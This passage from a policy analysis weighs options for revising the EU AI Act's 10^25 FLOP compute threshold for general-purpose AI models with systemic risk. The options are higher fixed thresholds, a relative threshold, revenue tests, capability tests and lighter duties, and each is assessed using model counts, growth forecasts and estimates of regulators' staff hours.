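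Nothing since then points to a decision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the AI Office has published answers to frequently asked questions about how the threshold affects a model's classification, but these help companies apply the current threshold.

### Higher fixed thresholds

The table shows how many models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are at or above each of several possible thresholds. It includes only the 25 models with a compute estimate. The other eight, all from OpenAI or Google, could each be above or below any of the higher thresholds.

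| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with an estimate | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

Of the two models at 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, only Grok-3 is clearly above it. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the proposed threshold. If none of the eight models without an estimate were above 10^26, a regulator using that threshold in mid-2025 would have covered xAI and possibly Anthropic, but not OpenAI or Google. OpenAI might still have been covered because of GPT-4.5, which an estimate based on its cost puts at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

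The chairs gave o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. A 10^26 threshold might have missed all three, which would have been odd for a rule aimed at such models.

A threshold three times the current one would fit the list better. It would cover 12 models, or up to 20 if all eight without an estimate are above it, which is close to the number that Erben and colleagues want to cover. It would still cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, but not the six companies with the smallest training runs. However, the estimates are too rough to choose between, say, 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the improvement would not last.

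If the largest training run grows g-fold a year, raising a fixed threshold by a factor of f restores the earlier distance from the frontier for

t = ln f ÷ ln g

years. With the 4.1-fold growth used in the hand forecast, a threefold rise lasts about nine months and a tenfold rise about 20. Kumar and Manning's median forecast tells a similar story. It has 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 47 a year later, so the number would pass 33 around May 2027, roughly two years after the count at 10^25 FLOP did. Fewer models than they expected may have crossed 10^26 so far, and in that case the rise would last longer.

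A tenfold rise would still reduce the work considerably. Suppose that at the end of 2028 there are 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, as in the median forecast, from 15 providers, with 23 new models and eight serious incidents a year. The formula for staff time then gives

400 × 15 + 200 × 23 + 40 × 81 + 100 × 8 = 14,640 hours

compared with 25,900 at the current threshold. The AI safety unit would have time for 14 full evaluations a year instead of three. It could test about three in five new models instead of fewer than one in ten. The number of providers is an assumption, as it was in the original calculation.

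Twice-yearly reviews fit badly with this procedure. A delegated act takes at least several weeks to prepare, and then there are normally three to six months for objections, so a change that officials agreed on at one review might take effect around the time of the next. Compute would have roughly doubled by then. To allow for growth between reviews, Erben and colleagues suggest setting each threshold high enough for the period ahead. They also suggest publishing a projected range, so that a company planning a training run of several months can estimate which rules will apply when it ends.

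### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold avoids repeated amendments. One version covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, in line with the 14 from the hand calculation. The current fixed threshold would cover 22 new models in 2025, rising to 48 in 2028.

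The total also stays small if models stop being covered once they fall below a tenth of the largest run. With 4.1-fold annual growth, a model as large as the largest run stays covered for about 1.6 years, and one that only just qualifies drops out almost at once. If the models are spread evenly between those extremes in terms of orders of magnitude, the average is 0.8 years. Fifteen new models a year then mean

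15 × 0.8 = 12

covered models at any time. If they came from eight providers, with one serious incident a year, the work would take about 6,800 hours, and the AI safety unit could test all 15 new models.

These results assume steady growth, but recorded growth has not been steady. The next table gives the threshold this rule would have produced since 2023.

| From | Largest known run (FLOP) | Threshold at one tenth (FLOP) |
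|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |

Until February 2025, the relative threshold would have been lower than the fixed one and would have covered more models. For example, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B were both trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Then a single release by xAI would have raised the relative threshold ninefold. As a result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, would not have been covered despite being trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

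GPT-5 would have been closer to the threshold. Epoch AI's median estimate for it is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its estimate for Grok 4. When OpenAI planned the training, it could not have known whether GPT-5 would be covered, because that depended on xAI's plans.

Erben and colleagues list this uncertainty among the disadvantages of a relative threshold. They also warn that a leading company could time its disclosures to move the threshold, and that the rule does not account for models that achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Basing the threshold on the general trend in training compute instead of the single largest run would prevent sudden jumps. The Commission could also calculate the threshold once a year and publish it in advance. This seems the most practical form of the idea, because companies would have a fixed threshold and know when it expires.

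### Adding a revenue test

Another option is to select companies by size as well as by the compute they use. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, does this. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish certain information about their new models and report serious safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois also combine compute with revenue.

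The revenue test makes little difference at 10^26 operations, because so few companies have trained models that large. Public estimates suggest three: xAI, OpenAI if the cost-based figure for GPT-4.5 is right, and Anthropic if the speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is right. All three have more than enough revenue to meet the test. The test is a safeguard for later years, when training runs of that size become cheap enough for smaller companies.

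At the EU's threshold, the test would remove a larger share of companies than of models. Eight companies on the mid-2025 list had probably offered a listed model in the EU. A $500 million revenue limit would exclude Inflection AI and, based on its 2025 revenue, probably Mistral AI. That would leave six companies and 23 of the original eight's 27 models, because the largest companies train most of the models. The AI Office would save the 800 hours assumed for two providers and some time on their models, but its main workload would remain.

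Mistral AI is also the only European company on the list, so an exemption that removed it and kept the American companies would look like protectionism, whatever its purpose. Revenue is a poor guide to risk as well, since a small company can release a capable model for anyone to download free. California's two stages partly solve this problem by keeping basic duties for smaller developers.

### Capability tests

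The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities, so testing models' capabilities directly would follow that definition most closely. Testing could add DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to the list of 33 models and remove Inflection-2, which many later models surpass even though they were trained with less compute.

The number of models covered would depend on where the Commission set the pass mark. A mark based on the original GPT-4 would now cover many models, including many below 10^25 FLOP. A mark based on the best current models would cover few, but the Commission would have to raise it whenever a better model appeared. A fixed score goes out of date just as a fixed compute threshold does, though it continues to represent the same level of capability.

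Companies also have doubts about relying on tests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now as an imperfect measure. It argues that developers quickly reach top scores on the available tests, new tests keep replacing old ones, and no standard approach exists. It therefore asks for a capability test as an optional alternative to the threshold. But a provider would then presumably choose whichever measure keeps its model from being covered.

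Tests also cannot replace the early warning that compute provides, so using both would work better. Another external study published by the Joint Research Centre proposes applying the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations only to models that pass a capability threshold. A compute threshold could determine which companies notify the Commission, and an inexpensive capability test could then identify the strongest models for officials to concentrate on. This would be more reliable than choosing them from the providers' own reports.

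### Keeping the threshold and easing the duties

The Commission could also leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and ask for less from older or weaker models, which would not need a delegated act. It could accept more arguments that a model presents no systemic risk, decide on them faster, or publish enforcement priorities, as the chairs suggested.

Under the introductory principles of the safety chapter in the European Commission's code of practice, the detail of documentation should already be proportionate to the risk, and companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The chapter also allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which may include exemptions from some reporting commitments. A start-up that has just crossed the threshold therefore need not do everything that OpenAI does.

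Regular work on the models already covered would also fall by almost half if the AI Office asked for full updates only on models that newer ones have not replaced. The office would still receive a notification for every new model above 10^25 FLOP, but notifications take little time.

The weakness of this approach is that it leaves the law unchanged, so a company whose model exceeds the threshold still has all the duties, even if the Commission has announced that it will not pursue minor failures. A later Commission could change its priorities. Companies with expensive lawyers would cope with that uncertainty more easily than the smaller ones the policy is meant to help. Age is also an imperfect guide to risk, because people can keep downloading and modifying an old open model long after its developer has stopped working on it.

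### Arguments for raising the threshold

The Act's definition of systemic risk supports a higher threshold because it concerns the most advanced models. Some models on the mid-2025 list, such as Inflection-2, were plainly no longer advanced. The Commission has always said that it wants the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, and by that standard a figure chosen for the models of 2023 is hard to defend.

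The shortage of staff is another reason. The chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, but it had about 36 in July 2026. Reviewing files on outdated models leaves staff less time for current ones. Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold should produce no more assessments than the regulator can manage, and suggest that officials raise it if their evaluations keep finding little risk. After a year of receiving documents, the AI Office should have some evidence on this.

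Smaller companies also have a legitimate complaint, because as chips improve, a training run of 10^25 FLOP becomes affordable for companies that cannot easily pay for adversarial testing and a security team. Lighter reporting requirements help them, but they still have to meet the underlying duties.

There is also political pressure to raise the threshold. Pinsent Masons noted in spring 2025 that a higher threshold would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, which followed criticism from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and from the American government. This pressure explains why the threshold may rise, but it has no bearing on whether the models are safe.

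### Arguments against

GPT-5 is the best counterexample, since it was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the current threshold but half of 10^26. The estimate is uncertain, so GPT-5 could be above 10^26. Even so, 10^26 is a poor place for the threshold because it leaves unclear whether a leading model is covered.

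Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing the same base models and improving them with further training that uses little compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time. GPT-5 does not fully fit their description, but it shows that a developer can reach the frontier with a smaller training run than its previous one. A rule based on ever larger runs will miss important models when this happens.

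More efficient training also changes what the current threshold means. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in March 2026 would then be as capable as one trained with

3^3 × 10^25 = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

in March 2023, or about 13 times as much as GPT-4 used. The models just above the threshold today would be much stronger than the two that the Commission named in 2023, and raising the threshold tenfold would exempt them. The rate of improvement is only an illustration, but the direction is not in doubt.

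Supporters of a higher threshold reply that the Commission can still designate individual models below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating a biology model trained on about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the current threshold. Designation is better in that case because lowering the threshold to reach one unusual model would also cover many ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning already counted 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023.

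For mainstream models, designation has a serious drawback. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission and prove that the model is harmless, whereas the Commission itself has to find a model below the threshold, gather the evidence and justify its decision. It would also no longer receive a notification before training began. An understaffed office could therefore have to do more work on each important model, and do it later.

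Whether to raise the threshold depends mainly on how many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP need the full duties, which can't be worked out from the total number of models. Suppose 40 new models exceed 10^25 FLOP in a year, 12 of them exceed 10^26, and five of the 28 in between are advanced enough to need the full duties. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would spare the AI Office 23 unnecessary files, or 4,600 hours at 200 hours each. But the office would have to find and designate the other five models itself. If that took more than 920 hours per model, the higher threshold would take more time than it saved, and a model left unexamined might also do harm. If none of the 28 needed the full duties, the total would still be 40, but raising the threshold would be an easy decision.

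A count far above the officials' expectations is therefore not an error in itself. A first filter like the one Heim and Koessler support will inevitably pick some harmless models. It works well as long as checking those models takes little effort and it rarely misses a dangerous one. The count shows how many models need checking, but evidence about the dangerous ones would have to come from the evaluations, incident reports and successful rebuttals in the AI Office's files. The Commission could publish totals from these files without revealing any company's secrets.
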